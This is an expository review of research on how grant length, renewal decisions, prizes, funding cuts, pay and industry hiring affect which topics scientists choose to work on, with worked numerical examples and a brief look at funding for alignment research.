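Doubling a grant's length raised the share who chose riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Since the average effect was close to zero, tenured professors must have become somewhat more willing to take risks and the others, if anything, less. An assistant professor who faces a tenure decision in three years gains little from a grant that lasts eight. The difference fits the HHMI results and suggests that a long grant would do less for the young researchers who are easiest to attract to a topic.

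### Trading money for time

In a second experiment, a donor offered each professor two imaginary grants, one longer than the other. Myers and Tham stated the size of the shorter grant and asked how large the longer one would have to be to make it equally attractive. They assumed that professors value a grant as

value = amount^γ × length^(1−γ)

where γ is the weight on money. Their main estimate of γ was 0.77, so a 1 percent increase in money is worth between three and four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time.

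With this value of γ, a professor offered $1 million over four years would accept an eight-year grant instead only if it were worth at least about $810,000. At that minimum, the professor would have about $100,000 a year to spend rather than $250,000. Professors presumably accept so much less each year because they expect to win other grants, which would also explain why they won't give up much money for the extra years.

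In 2015, one of the NIH's institutes offered scientists a similar trade. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) lasted about 30 percent longer than the grants it replaced but provided 10 to 20 percent less money in total. According to the formula, the average professor would give up only about 8 percent of the total funding for that much extra time. MIRA also came with more flexibility and less paperwork, which the formula doesn't include. Some scientists liked the trade, while others feared that laboratories would have to lay people off.

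Longer grants will attract some kinds of scientist more than others. Professors were more willing to accept less money for a longer grant if their research was less expensive, if they found it hard to raise money elsewhere, or if they disliked risk. A funder who lengthens its grants to encourage bold research may therefore attract more cautious applicants. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

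These results all depend on professors predicting their own behaviour. The professors seem to have answered honestly, since the salaries they reported mostly matched the official figures where universities publish them. But their predictions could still be wrong, because few of them have ever had a ten-year grant.

### What happens at renewal

Scientists who change topic during an NIH grant are less likely to have it renewed. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) followed 103,164 funding periods that began between 1980 and 2015. About 45 percent led to a renewal.

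They measured changes of topic with the National Library of Medicine's subject headings. For each grant, they counted the pairs of headings that appeared on the same paper and calculated the share that were new to the scientist. If a virologist who had always studied influenza in mice published a paper on influenza in ferrets, "influenza" and "ferrets" would be a new pair. The tenth of grants with the most new pairs had a renewal rate 6.9 percentage points below the tenth with the fewest, after allowing for the scientist's age, citations, earlier funding and other factors.

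The penalty was about as large when the scientist's original proposal was already far from their earlier work. So the NIH seems to have paid some scientists to move to a new topic and then been less willing to keep funding their work on it. It was also less willing to renew grants that produced the mixture of highly cited and rarely cited papers that HHMI investigators produced. Grants with the widest gap between their most and least cited papers had a renewal rate 9.5 percentage points lower than those with the narrowest gap.

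The reviewers don't seem to dislike new ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt separately counted pairs of headings that were new to all of biomedicine, and grants with more of these pairs were more likely to be renewed. A scientist who does something new with a topic they know therefore has a better chance of renewal than one who takes up a topic that other people already know well.

Some of the penalty may be deserved, because reviewers may have been responding to the weaker results that the pivot penalty predicts. Allowing for the number of papers and the journals they appeared in reduced some of the penalties Azoulay and Greenblatt found, but did not remove them. When the NIH did renew the grants of scientists who had moved further, inventors later cited the resulting papers more often in patents, although these scientists published less in the next period.

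Another possible explanation is that scientists who changed topic were less likely to apply for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt could see which grants the NIH renewed, but not who applied. A scientist who used a muscle grant to start work on nerves might let it end and apply for a new grant on nerves, which would look like a failure to renew. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most scientists do apply, because the renewal rate in their sample was close to the NIH's published success rate for renewal applications. But the few who don't could include many of the people who changed topic, and it would not take many to produce a 7-point gap.

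A funder who wants people to stay with a new topic should therefore consider both how long the first grant lasts and who will decide on renewal. On most of Azoulay and Greenblatt's measures, the penalty for risk at renewal was larger for scientists with their first NIH grant than for others, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

### Would scientists make bolder choices themselves?

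Scientists say they would be a little more adventurous than the NIH if they controlled its budget. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed 313 NIH-funded biomedical scientists sets of four real project summaries, each with 30 invented reviewer scores, and asked them to rank the projects for funding. The NIH relies mainly on the average score. The scientists also cared most about the average, but preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about.

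Suppose every reviewer gives one project 7 out of 9, while half give another project 9 and half give it 5. Both average 7, but the second project's scores have a variance of 4. Carson and colleagues estimated that scientists would give up 0.1 points of average score for one more unit of variance, so they would treat the second project like one that every reviewer gave 7.4.

This preference was stronger when the project was close to a scientist's own expertise, which is some evidence against the fear that specialists block unusual work in their field. It was weaker when money was tight. Carson and colleagues asked another 250 scientists to choose four projects out of ten, then told them they could afford only three. The scientists tended to drop a project that had divided the reviewers.

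Using the scientists' preferences instead of the simple average would change perhaps 5 to 10 percent of funding decisions. That would not necessarily help people who change topic, because reviewers can disagree about a specialist's new theory but all agree that a newcomer lacks experience. The scientists were also spending imaginary money, and would not have to explain a failed project to Congress.

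### Freedom to spend the money

Scientists describe much larger changes when asked what they would do without any restrictions. The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research. The application took less than half an hour, the first winners heard within 48 hours, and the programme made more than 260 grants that year. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reports that 78 percent of the recipients the founders later surveyed said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. In the founders' full article for the online magazine Future, 62 percent said they would work outside their usual field, and 44 percent said they would pursue more ideas that others think unlikely.

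This is good evidence that many scientists feel constrained, but poor evidence of what they would do with more freedom. Only 81 recipients answered, and they were not typical scientists. Applicants had to be working on COVID-19 already, so many had probably just changed topic. People may also exaggerate the difference a funder makes. In the same survey, 64 percent said their COVID-19 project would not have happened without Fast Grants, yet the founders themselves thought it quite possible that most would eventually have found the money elsewhere.

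The professors in Myers and Tham's survey could also spend their imaginary grant on any project, but only a third named less familiar work as one of their two main changes. The other survey asked about freeing all of a scientist's existing money, which would remove obligations to old projects. An extra grant leaves those obligations in place, which might explain part of the gap between the two results.

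Scientists who are free to choose their topics don't always change direction. HHMI investigators did, but the grants at Leuven, which also left the topic to the professor, seem to have made little difference. HHMI's scientists may have been more adventurous to begin with, or they may have needed its tolerance of failure as well as the freedom. In either case, a funder who removes restrictions from an ordinary grant should expect a much smaller change than the Fast Grants survey suggests.

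### Prizes

A prize pays for work already done, so it can influence a topic only through other scientists' expectations or the winner's later choices. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied the first of these, using data on more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines to compare topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 percent more papers and attracted 37 percent more newcomers than the others. Research funding did not explain the difference.

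This would make prizes a cheap way to attract people to a topic, since one award can change how thousands of scientists see it. But prize committees try to pick important work, and they may notice that a topic is about to take off before this shows in the number of papers. Matching topics on their past growth would not correct for this. Growth was greater when the prize came with money or honoured recent research, but a topic with a recent discovery is more likely to grow even without a prize.

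Prize winners may themselves leave the topic. The Fields medallists whom Borjas and Doran studied turned to unfamiliar subjects after the medal. They had published at about the same rate as the other contenders before winning, but their output fell afterwards, and the change of subjects accounted for roughly half of the fall. The medal comes with only about 15,000 Canadian dollars, and mathematicians need little equipment, so money can hardly be the reason they changed subjects. More likely, they no longer had to prove themselves and were free to spend years learning something new. A funder who gives a prize to the leading researcher on a neglected topic may therefore attract other people to the topic but also make it easier for that researcher to leave it.

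## What happens to a topic when its money stops?

Scientists who win a targeted NIH grant tend to move gradually away from its topic within a few years. When an established topic loses funding, its researchers often look for money elsewhere before they give up the topic. A laboratory that can't find any may lose its students and staff, and replacing them is slow.

### After a targeted grant ends

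Researchers who won NIH calls at first published papers very similar to the call's objectives, but the similarity fell a few years after the award, according to the summary of Myers's results in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023). ACSH, describing Myers's 2018 draft, reports that many researchers went back to their "primary interests" when the award ended, and quotes the draft's judgement that lasting change would probably take "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

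Neither summary gives the size of the drift. The appendix to Myers's article reports that papers by scientists who answered calls had an average similarity score, presumably measured against the call, of 83 before they applied and 59 after the decision. That is a fall of 29 percent, but the averages include applicants who weren't funded. Between the same two periods, the average impact factor of the journals scientists published in also fell by more than half, both for those who answered calls and for those in the open competition. A real fall that large is hard to believe, so the two periods may not be comparable.

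Myers followed the winners for five years after the decision. A typical targeted grant lasted four years, so he saw only about one year without the money. That may be long enough to show that the winners' interest in a topic fades as a project finishes, but not to show where they eventually settled. Scientists also leave topics they chose freely, so we would need the same measurements for open grants to know whether the winners of targeted grants left unusually fast.

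It is hard to stay on a topic after its funder has moved to others. The NIH seldom repeats a call for proposals. Winners can apply to renew their grants, but Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the agency was less likely to renew the grants of scientists who had changed topic.

Suppose the grant ends for the invented virologist who switched from influenza to bacteria for $2 million, and either topic now offers a 20 percent chance of an ordinary $1 million grant. Counting expected money, credit and interest, influenza is worth $400,000 to the virologist and bacteria $340,000. The virologist has already paid the $250,000 cost of switching to bacteria, so it no longer affects the decision. The virologist returns to influenza if switching back costs less than the $60,000 difference in value, and stays with bacteria if it costs more.

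Most scientists who answered NIH calls had moved only a short way from their earlier topics, and had probably kept the skills and equipment they needed to go back. A longer move costs the funder more, but by this reasoning it should be more likely to last. A scientist may also come to enjoy the new topic or make a name in it, which would raise its value to them. All this follows from the model and can't be tested with Myers's data, because so few of the scientists he studied moved far.

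### Stem cells after 2001

The 2001 restrictions on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research set American scientists back for only a few years. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that American output in the field was 35 to 40 percent lower than it would have been without them. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the field recovered between 2004 and 2007.

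To estimate what would have happened without the restrictions, the study counted later papers, from the United States and abroad, that cited the key stem cell papers published before the policy. It did the same for RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the policy didn't affect. If Americans had lost ground in both fields, the cause would probably have been something other than the stem cell policy. But some American laboratories may have responded to the restrictions by taking up RNA interference, which would have raised the American share of that field and made the damage to stem cell research look worse than it was.

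Researchers at elite universities, who seem to have found other money, recovered almost completely. Work with foreign partners suffered less than work done only in the United States.

Scientists could use other money for work that the government wouldn't fund, but they had to raise it and then set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told a reporter, "I'm limiting my effort in this field" (The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*).

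Stem cell research may be close to the best case for a topic that loses public money. Many scientists thought the field was about to produce important discoveries, and many disagreed with the policy. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a restriction most under these conditions, provided they could find other funding. A neglected topic would be much less likely to recover if scientists had taken it up mainly because a funder paid them to.

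### When a federal programme shrinks

The broadest evidence on cuts comes from *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023), which studies university researchers whose field suddenly lost much of its federal funding. Its data cover every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 and everyone those grants paid. The paper identifies 61 narrow federal programmes, such as cardiovascular research, whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in one year and later recovered. It then compares about 1,300 people who had got most of their money from these programmes with 16,700 who had relied on programmes without such a cut.

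The cuts were sudden and temporary, so they were unlikely to reflect a loss of scientific promise. Agencies often made such cuts because of unexpected budget shortfalls, sometimes after Congress earmarked money for something unrelated.

| Outcome for a researcher | Change after the cut |
|---|---:|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | +29% |
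| Publications | −15% |
| Publications in basic research | −26% |
| Publications later cited in patents | +29% |
| Yearly chance of being an inventor on a patent | about doubled |
| Yearly chance of starting a high-tech company | −80% |
| Chance of working at a university | −30% |

Private money replaced part of the lost federal funding, but companies' contracts often claim the rights to what researchers discover, whereas federal grants usually leave them free to publish or sell it. Of the researchers' patents that companies owned, more than 40 percent belonged to a company that had funded the research. Most of the extra patents were seldom cited by later inventors. Babina and colleagues didn't track topics, but the fall in basic research and the rise in papers useful to inventors suggest that the cuts changed the direction of research as well as its quantity.

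Some of the percentages make the effects look larger than they are. Only 0.23 percent of the researchers were inventors on a patent in an average year, so even a doubling affects very few people. The estimate for publications is rough and covers only biomedical journals, although the decline is clearer for the more prominent ones. The fall in university employment, from about 50 percent to 35 percent, is large in absolute terms too.

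The cuts mainly affected researchers who hadn't won a grant recently and would soon need a new one. A researcher in the first year of a four-year grant could wait for the programme to recover. Programmes took less than three years, on average, to return to their old budgets, but the affected researchers' federal funding stayed lower for at least five years.

Even a late payment can cause a laboratory to lose staff. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of laboratories that had to wait for money from the NIH. In laboratories with a single NIH grant, the delay led people to leave universities, and relative earnings fell by 20 percent. Employment did not change in laboratories with more than one grant, probably because they could move money between grants. A funder who wants a new topic to survive interruptions might therefore encourage its researchers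 to find a second source of money before the first runs out.

### What a surge leaves behind

A rapid increase in funding can also leave a field in trouble when the increase ends. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from under $14 billion to about $27 billion. After that, the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research. The share of applicants who won research grants fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006, although the NIH still had nearly twice as much money as in 1998.

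Part of the reason is that grants last several years. Suppose a funder spends $400 million a year on grants that each cost $1 million a year for four years. It supports 400 grants at a time and makes 100 new grants a year as old ones end. Its budget then grows by $80 million a year for five years, to $800 million.

In each of the first four years of growth, the funder can make 180 awards, 100 to replace grants that are ending and 80 with the new money. In the fifth year, the 180 grants from the first year end, so it can make 260. In the sixth year, the budget stops growing, so it can make only 180. If 780 scientists apply in each of the last two years, their chance of winning drops from 33 to 23 percent even though no one has cut the budget.

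The number of applicants is also likely to keep rising. Scientists who win grants during a surge hire students and postdocs, many of whom will want grants of their own five or ten years later. Universities put up buildings and hire staff, expecting grants to pay for them. If these commitments bring the number of applicants to 1,000, the chance of winning falls to 18 percent, well below the 33 percent scientists saw when they decided to enter the field.

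The NIH doubling covered most of medical research, so dissatisfied scientists couldn't simply move to another medical topic where money was easier to get. If a surge for a single topic ended, scientists could move to other topics, which would be better for them but worse for the topic, since it would probably lose the people with the best alternatives first. Alignment research could face this problem because some of its largest donors own shares in AI companies, and their giving may rise and fall with share prices.

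A funder can limit the damage by growing more slowly or by saving some money in good years for later grants. It could also spend more on permanent research staff and less on students who will need their own laboratories.

### The American cuts since 2025

In 2025, US agencies terminated or froze thousands of research grants. Courts and settlements later restored some of them. New research funded by the NIH fell by 24 percent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2026), which criticises the cuts. The success rate for research project grants fell from 18.5 to 13 percent, according to NIH figures relayed in a blog post, *NIH Fellowship awards for FY2025 by race* (2026). If both figures cover the same kinds of grant, applications must have risen by about 8 percent.

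New awards fell partly because of a smaller budget and partly because the NIH began paying for more grants in full at the start instead of a year at a time. A funder that pays for all four years of a grant at once can make only a quarter as many new awards with the same money that year, although it owes less in later years.

The NIH has also largely stopped requesting research on specific topics. It used to publish as many as 850 notices a year making such requests, but in 2025 it published 120. Scientists can still propose those topics in the open competition, so funding for them may not have fallen as much as the number of notices. But a scientist who moved to a topic in response to an earlier notice is now less likely to find another notice.

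Rohner and colleagues found that economists wrote fewer papers using the words the government was screening for, which is the best measurement so far of a change in research content. It is too early to expect similar evidence from most laboratory sciences, because many papers published in 2026 report work that began before the cuts.

Evidence that scientists are leaving the United States mostly concerns their intentions. In March 2025, three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 people who answered a poll by the journal *Nature* said they were considering leaving. The respondents chose to take part, and worried scientists had more reason to. *Nature* also reported that American scientists sent 32 percent more applications for foreign jobs through its careers site in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier. Applying takes more effort than answering a poll, but many applicants will not get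 an offer, and some who do will stay.

The cuts may have made scientists cheaper to attract to new topics. Applying for a $1 million NIH grant was worth an expected $185,000 at the old success rate and is worth $130,000 at the new one. By the simple model of topic choice, another funder could now offer $55,000 less in expected money and be just as attractive. But scientists who come because they have lost their usual funding may be especially tempted to relabel their old work, and quick to leave if that funding returns.

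### Does losing money have the opposite effect to gaining it?

Funding increases may have the opposite effect of cuts on researchers already in a field, who don't have to learn a new topic to use the money. Babina and colleagues report that large increases in a programme's funding gave "symmetric but noisier results", so the extra money seems to have led to more papers and fewer patents.

Scientists are slow to change topics, whether funding becomes more or less available. Most ignore a generous offer to work on something unfamiliar, and many stem cell researchers stayed in their field when federal money became harder to use. The difficulty of switching topics can explain both. It also explains why brief funding has so little lasting effect on scientists who moved only to a nearby topic, because they still know their old topic best.

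A funding cut is harder to reverse once people leave research. A laboratory can lose a trained postdoc within months of a missed payment, but training a new one takes years, and the person who left may have a better-paid job by the time the money returns. A funder who cuts a programme for two years and then restores its budget is therefore unlikely to get the same field back.

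## How much pay will scientists give up to choose their own topics?

Young biologists accept, on average, roughly 20 to 30 percent less pay for jobs that let them publish or continue their own research. But some PhD students wouldn't give up publishing for almost any salary, while about a quarter would give it up without extra pay. A funder can therefore hire people who already care about a topic for less than it would have to pay others. If it raises salaries to attract more people, though, some of the new applicants may care only about the money.

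### Freedom as part of the salary

Universities mostly let researchers decide what to study and how, while firms tell them. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, treat this as the essential difference between the two and work out which is the better place to carry out a research project.

In their model, a scientist can work on a project in the practical way, which is the most likely to lead to a product, or do something else that may be more fun. Scientists don't know which they will prefer until they have seen the project. For example, a biologist who enjoys a certain kind of experiment has to study the latest results before finding out whether that experiment would help. A university lets the scientist choose, so it only has to match what the scientist could earn in another occupation, R. A firm always insists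 on the practical work and has to pay for the chance that the scientist would rather not do it:

university wage = R

firm wage = R + (1 − α) × z

α is the chance that the scientist will prefer the practical work, and z is the extra pay that would make up for having to do it when they would rather not. Suppose R is $100,000, α is 60 percent and z is $50,000. The firm has to pay $120,000, and the extra $20,000 is a compensating differential. The firm can't avoid it by promising freedom, because once the scientist has joined, it gains by directing them anyway, which it could do by buying equipment that is useful only for the practical work.

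The firm gets practical work in the 40 percent of cases when a university wouldn't, and pays 40 percent of z for it. It therefore does better than a university whenever the expected value of a scientist's practical work is more than z, which is $50,000 in this example.

Aghion and colleagues use this to explain why universities do early research and firms do the later stages. They imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, wages matter little compared with keeping everyone on the task. After the first stage, there may be only a one in 1,000 chance that the other nine will succeed, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million. Cheaper scientists who sometimes work on other things may then be the better choice.

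In another of their examples, an eight-stage project has a 7.8 percent chance of success if it stays in academia for three stages, but 4.4 percent if a firm takes over after one. The firm would hire only about two scientists for the second stage because its scientists are expensive. The example exaggerates academia's advantage by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing, so a university can hire any number of them. The model leaves out ideas that scientists discover by chance when they stray from the project, but Aghion and colleagues add these in an extension, which strengthens the case for academia.

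By the same reasoning, bonuses are an expensive way to steer academics. Professors know whether they like the practical work when they choose what to do. It takes a $50,000 bonus to persuade those who don't, and the university must also pay it to those who do. If basic salaries stay the same, each scientist costs $150,000, compared with $120,000 at the firm. NIH calls for proposals overpay insiders in the same way.

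### Several offers to the same biologist

You can't tell how much salary scientists give up for freedom just by comparing the pay of those who have it with the pay of those who don't, because more capable scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. They gain more from publishing, since they are more likely to be first to a discovery, and they can afford to give up some salary.

Suppose firms offer a strong scientist $120,000 for a job that doesn't allow publishing or $96,000 for one that does, and offer a weaker scientist $80,000 or $64,000. Each would give up 20 percent of their pay to publish. If only the strong scientist takes the job with publishing, we see salaries of $96,000 and $80,000, and jobs with publishing appear to pay 20 percent more.

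Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. The main sample was 164 job offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoc and had more than one offer, according to Williams's (2015) lecture slides *Scientific workforce*. Stern recorded whether each employer allowed scientists to publish, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral research.

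When Stern compared job offers across people, jobs with more science seemed to pay more. But among the offers each person received, the jobs with more science paid less, even after Stern excluded academic jobs. Aghion and colleagues put this pay cut at roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary.

Employers that let biologists continue their own research also tended to let them publish, so it is hard to tell how much pay the biologists gave up for each. Publishing can also help a scientist get a better-paid job later, so some of the pay they gave up may have been an investment in future earnings.

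The comparison also assumes that a biologist's offers are equally serious and that employers judge the biologist's ability the same way. If firms that allow publishing are worse at spotting talent, they might offer less for that reason. Stern tried to collect only final offers and found that accepted offers looked much like rejected ones, but the sample was small, at 66 people.

For two reasons, the discount may understate how much scientists value freedom. Science can make a firm more productive, and the firm may share the gain with its scientists. In a simplified version of Stern's model from Myers's lecture slides, a scientist who could earn $100,000 without doing science gets this much from a firm that does it:

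wage = $100,000 × (1 + scientist's share of the gain − taste for science)

Suppose a scientist would give up 30 percent of a $100,000 salary to do science, but the firm passes on a gain worth 5 percent. The wage is then $75,000. We would see a discount of 25 percent, which understates the scientist's taste for science by 5 percentage points.

Aghion and colleagues also point out that Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job. A biologist who would never work for a firm doesn't get offers from firms. If half of all biologists would move to a firm for an extra 25 percent and the other half wouldn't move for any salary, the offers would show a premium of 25 percent, and we would learn nothing about the biologists who wouldn't move.

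### The price of publishing

A survey can include people who would never apply for a job that didn't let them publish. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industry research jobs that differed only in how much they let scientists publish. The difference between a person's answers was the extra pay they would want for giving up publishing. Their later study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs.

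In the larger survey, the median candidate wanted 18 percent more pay to accept a job that didn't allow publishing, and 24 percent of candidates wanted nothing extra, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015).

This is close to what Stern found, though the candidates put a price only on being able to publish, and the jobs were hypothetical. Someone who asks for an extra $18,000 in a survey might accept $5,000 if that were the only offer, or might find after a year of secrecy that $18,000 wasn't enough.

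The candidates who most expected to work in industrial research cared less about publishing, and over a third of them would have given it up for no extra pay. A firm that wants secrecy can hire these people without paying a premium, even though most scientists would demand one. The premium we see in the job market therefore depends on how many jobs restrict publishing. If firms needed more people than the indifferent group could supply, they would have to pay a premium to hire other scientists.

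The firm might get weaker scientists this way. Candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also expected higher salaries when they could publish, so a firm that allows publishing may hire a star for less than a firm that forbids it would have to pay, but for more than it would pay an average scientist.

Scientists also want to publish for different reasons. Candidates put a higher price on publishing if they wanted recognition from other scientists or wanted to contribute to society, and a lower price if they cared more about money. Some of the life scientists saw publishing as a burden. Sauermann and Roach suggest that someone who publishes to get a better job may soon ask for a raise or leave, whereas someone who publishes to advance science may accept lower pay for longer. If both accept the same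 pay cut, an employer can't tell which motive each has.

### Who goes into industry

Scientists who go into industry seem to do so because they want different things, rather than because they failed to get academic jobs. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary, access to resources, and work close to a finished product.

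Students might say this because their academic prospects are poor, so it helps to know what they wanted before they looked for work. For *Academia or Industry?*, a preliminary draft, Roach and Sauermann (2024) surveyed more than 3,000 people during their doctorates and again when they had jobs. Their earlier preferences, rather than their ability, explained who went into industrial research and who got a tenure-track post. Among those who stayed in academia, however, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track post.

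These preferences can change. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a study of 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities. When they started, 80 percent were interested in an academic career, but a third of those had lost interest entirely by the time they neared graduation. If a funder pays for a five-year PhD because the student loves academic research, the student may no longer love it by the end.

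Firms may have reason to pay for people with a stronger taste for science. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance of Scientists* matches a survey of PhD scientists and engineers in industry with their patents. Those who wanted intellectual challenge, independence and a chance to contribute to society produced more novel patents with more impact. But firms may give their best inventors the most interesting work and the most independence, which could lead those inventors to value both more.

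### Professors' salaries

Professors who are already free to choose their topics can't expect to earn much more by publishing more. For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,357 American professors about their income, their work and whom they hoped it would reach. The experiments with imaginary grants were based on this survey. The professors earned about $150,000 a year on average, and earnings varied much more within fields than between them.

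Professors' universities, ranks, duties and sources of income account for about half of the variation in their earnings. Research output accounts for only a little, although an extra paper is associated with a larger difference in pay in some fields than in others. If output has so little to do with salary, changing topics probably won't affect salary much either, unless the change leads to a new job or to outside work such as consulting.

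Some professors mainly write papers for other academics, while others make tools and products for businesses or advise policymakers. The second group said they were more willing to take risks in their personal lives. That might make them easier to attract to an uncertain new topic, but Myers and colleagues report only correlations. Older professors aimed at much the same audiences as younger ones, so there is no sign that professors change audiences once they have secure jobs. A single survey can't rule this out, because the older professors may have started with different aims.

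Funders may be able to compensate scientists for giving up their freedom more cheaply with salary than with grants. A quarter of the average professor's income is about $37,500 a year, far less than the extra $1 million a year in grants estimated in Myers's draft for a short change of topic. Scientists can spend a raise on themselves, which they mostly can't do with a grant. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Stern's biologists were choosing their first long-term job and had no laboratory to leave behind. An established scientist who changes topic may need staff and equipment as well as a raise.

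### Does higher pay attract people who care less?

Low pay discourages people who don't care about a topic, but it also discourages people who care and have good alternatives. Suppose four researchers are considering a job on a neglected topic. Two of them would give up $80,000 a year to work on it, and the other two wouldn't give up anything.

| Researcher | Salary elsewhere | Value of working on the topic | Lowest acceptable salary |
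|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average, cares about the topic | $130,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Average, doesn't care | $130,000 | $0 | $130,000 |
| Excellent, cares about the topic | $250,000 | $80,000 | $170,000 |
| Excellent, doesn't care | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |

At $100,000, only the average researcher who cares will take the job. At $140,000, someone who doesn't care will take it too, and at $180,000, so will the excellent researcher who cares. An employer that raised the salary only to $140,000 would seem to have confirmed the fear that money attracts the wrong people. An alignment nonprofit that pays far less than AI companies do may be missing excellent researchers who care, even if everyone it hires is devoted to the work.

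Experiments in public service have found both effects. When Mexico's government recruited development workers in 2011, it offered 5,000 pesos a month in some randomly chosen places and 3,750 in others. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) found that the higher salary attracted more capable applicants who were no less motivated to serve the public.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied recruitment for a new job as a village health promoter in Uganda. People who expected the job to pay more thought it would do less for the community, and higher expected pay made those who most wanted to help others less likely to apply. People with that motivation tended to stay longer and do better work.

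The harm may depend on how well the employer chooses among applicants. In Zambia, the government recruited health workers by advertising career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) found that career prospects attracted applicants who, on average, cared less about helping others. But the people hired through the career advertisements cared just as much as those hired elsewhere and were more talented. Child malnutrition fell by 25 percent in the areas they served, compared with the others.

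Ability probably matters more in research than in these jobs, which is a reason to pay well. But motives may also matter more, because a supervisor can count a health worker's visits, while a funder can't easily tell whether a scientist is working on the hardest part of a problem or the part that will look best in the next application. A scientist who came for the salary also has more reason to relabel old work, and to leave when someone else offers more.

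A funder who raises salaries should therefore choose among applicants more carefully. It could look for people who worked on the topic before there was much money in it, though this would favour insiders over the newcomers it may be trying to attract. For newcomers, it could offer a few months of modestly paid work on the topic before a permanent job. The trial would have to pay enough to live on, because otherwise some excellent people couldn't afford to accept.

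## What has industry hiring done to the topics of machine learning research?

Companies have hired a large share of AI researchers, and those researchers publish far fewer papers afterwards, especially on subjects outside AI. It is less clear whether the hiring has changed what the remaining academics study. Company research covers a narrower range of topics than university research, but research at some of the best-known universities is also narrow, and those universities may have chosen their topics independently of companies.

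### Who moves, and for how much money

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to employment records. By 2019, 68 percent of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48 percent in 2001. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent over the 2010s and early 2020s. If nobody came back, 20 percent would leave within ten years at the old rate and 29 percent at the new one. Among academics under 40, the annual rate was 6.6 percent in 2021.

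Some of the early concern about industry hiring was about professors. Gofman and Jin found that when tech companies hired AI professors, fewer of the professors' students founded start-ups, according to *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026). But few professors leave for industry in any one year. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey of university departments, 7.5 percent of faculty losses were to industry, 39 percent to retirement and 38 percent to jobs at other universities (*Faculty Growth & Attrition*). At that rate, a department that loses two people a year, the survey median, would lose one to industry about every seven years.

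The survey covers all of computing, so AI groups may lose more than that. A count of departures also leaves out professors who keep their posts while working part-time for a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics were earning a growing share of their income from second jobs.

Universities also struggle to hire new professors. In 2025, about a quarter of attempts to fill tenure-track posts failed. Among departments with an unfilled post, 46 percent told CRA that the main reason was candidates turning them down, and 21 percent said it was a lack of qualified candidates. Some of the people who declined probably chose another university. But CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* also found that the number of assistant professors had fallen by 6.6 percent in the departments it tracks.

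The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field. In 2024, 63 percent of new PhDs went into industry and 32 percent stayed in academia. Stanford HAI describes industry's share as flat since 2022 but also credits academia with all the growth. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if industry's share had stayed at 63 percent, industry would have taken about 14 of every 22 extra graduates. Under either claim, industry's share has stopped rising for now.

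The pay gap between industry and academia is much larger at the top than on average. At the 99th percentile, AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, while those in academia earned $392,000, up from $301,000 (all in 2015 dollars). Between 2011 and 2021, the average man earned $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and the average woman $113,000 and $77,000. These figures, from Akcigit and colleagues, include shares when they vest and options when employees exercise them, but not unexercised options or later gains in share prices, so they probably miss much of what the early employees of a successful AI company earn.

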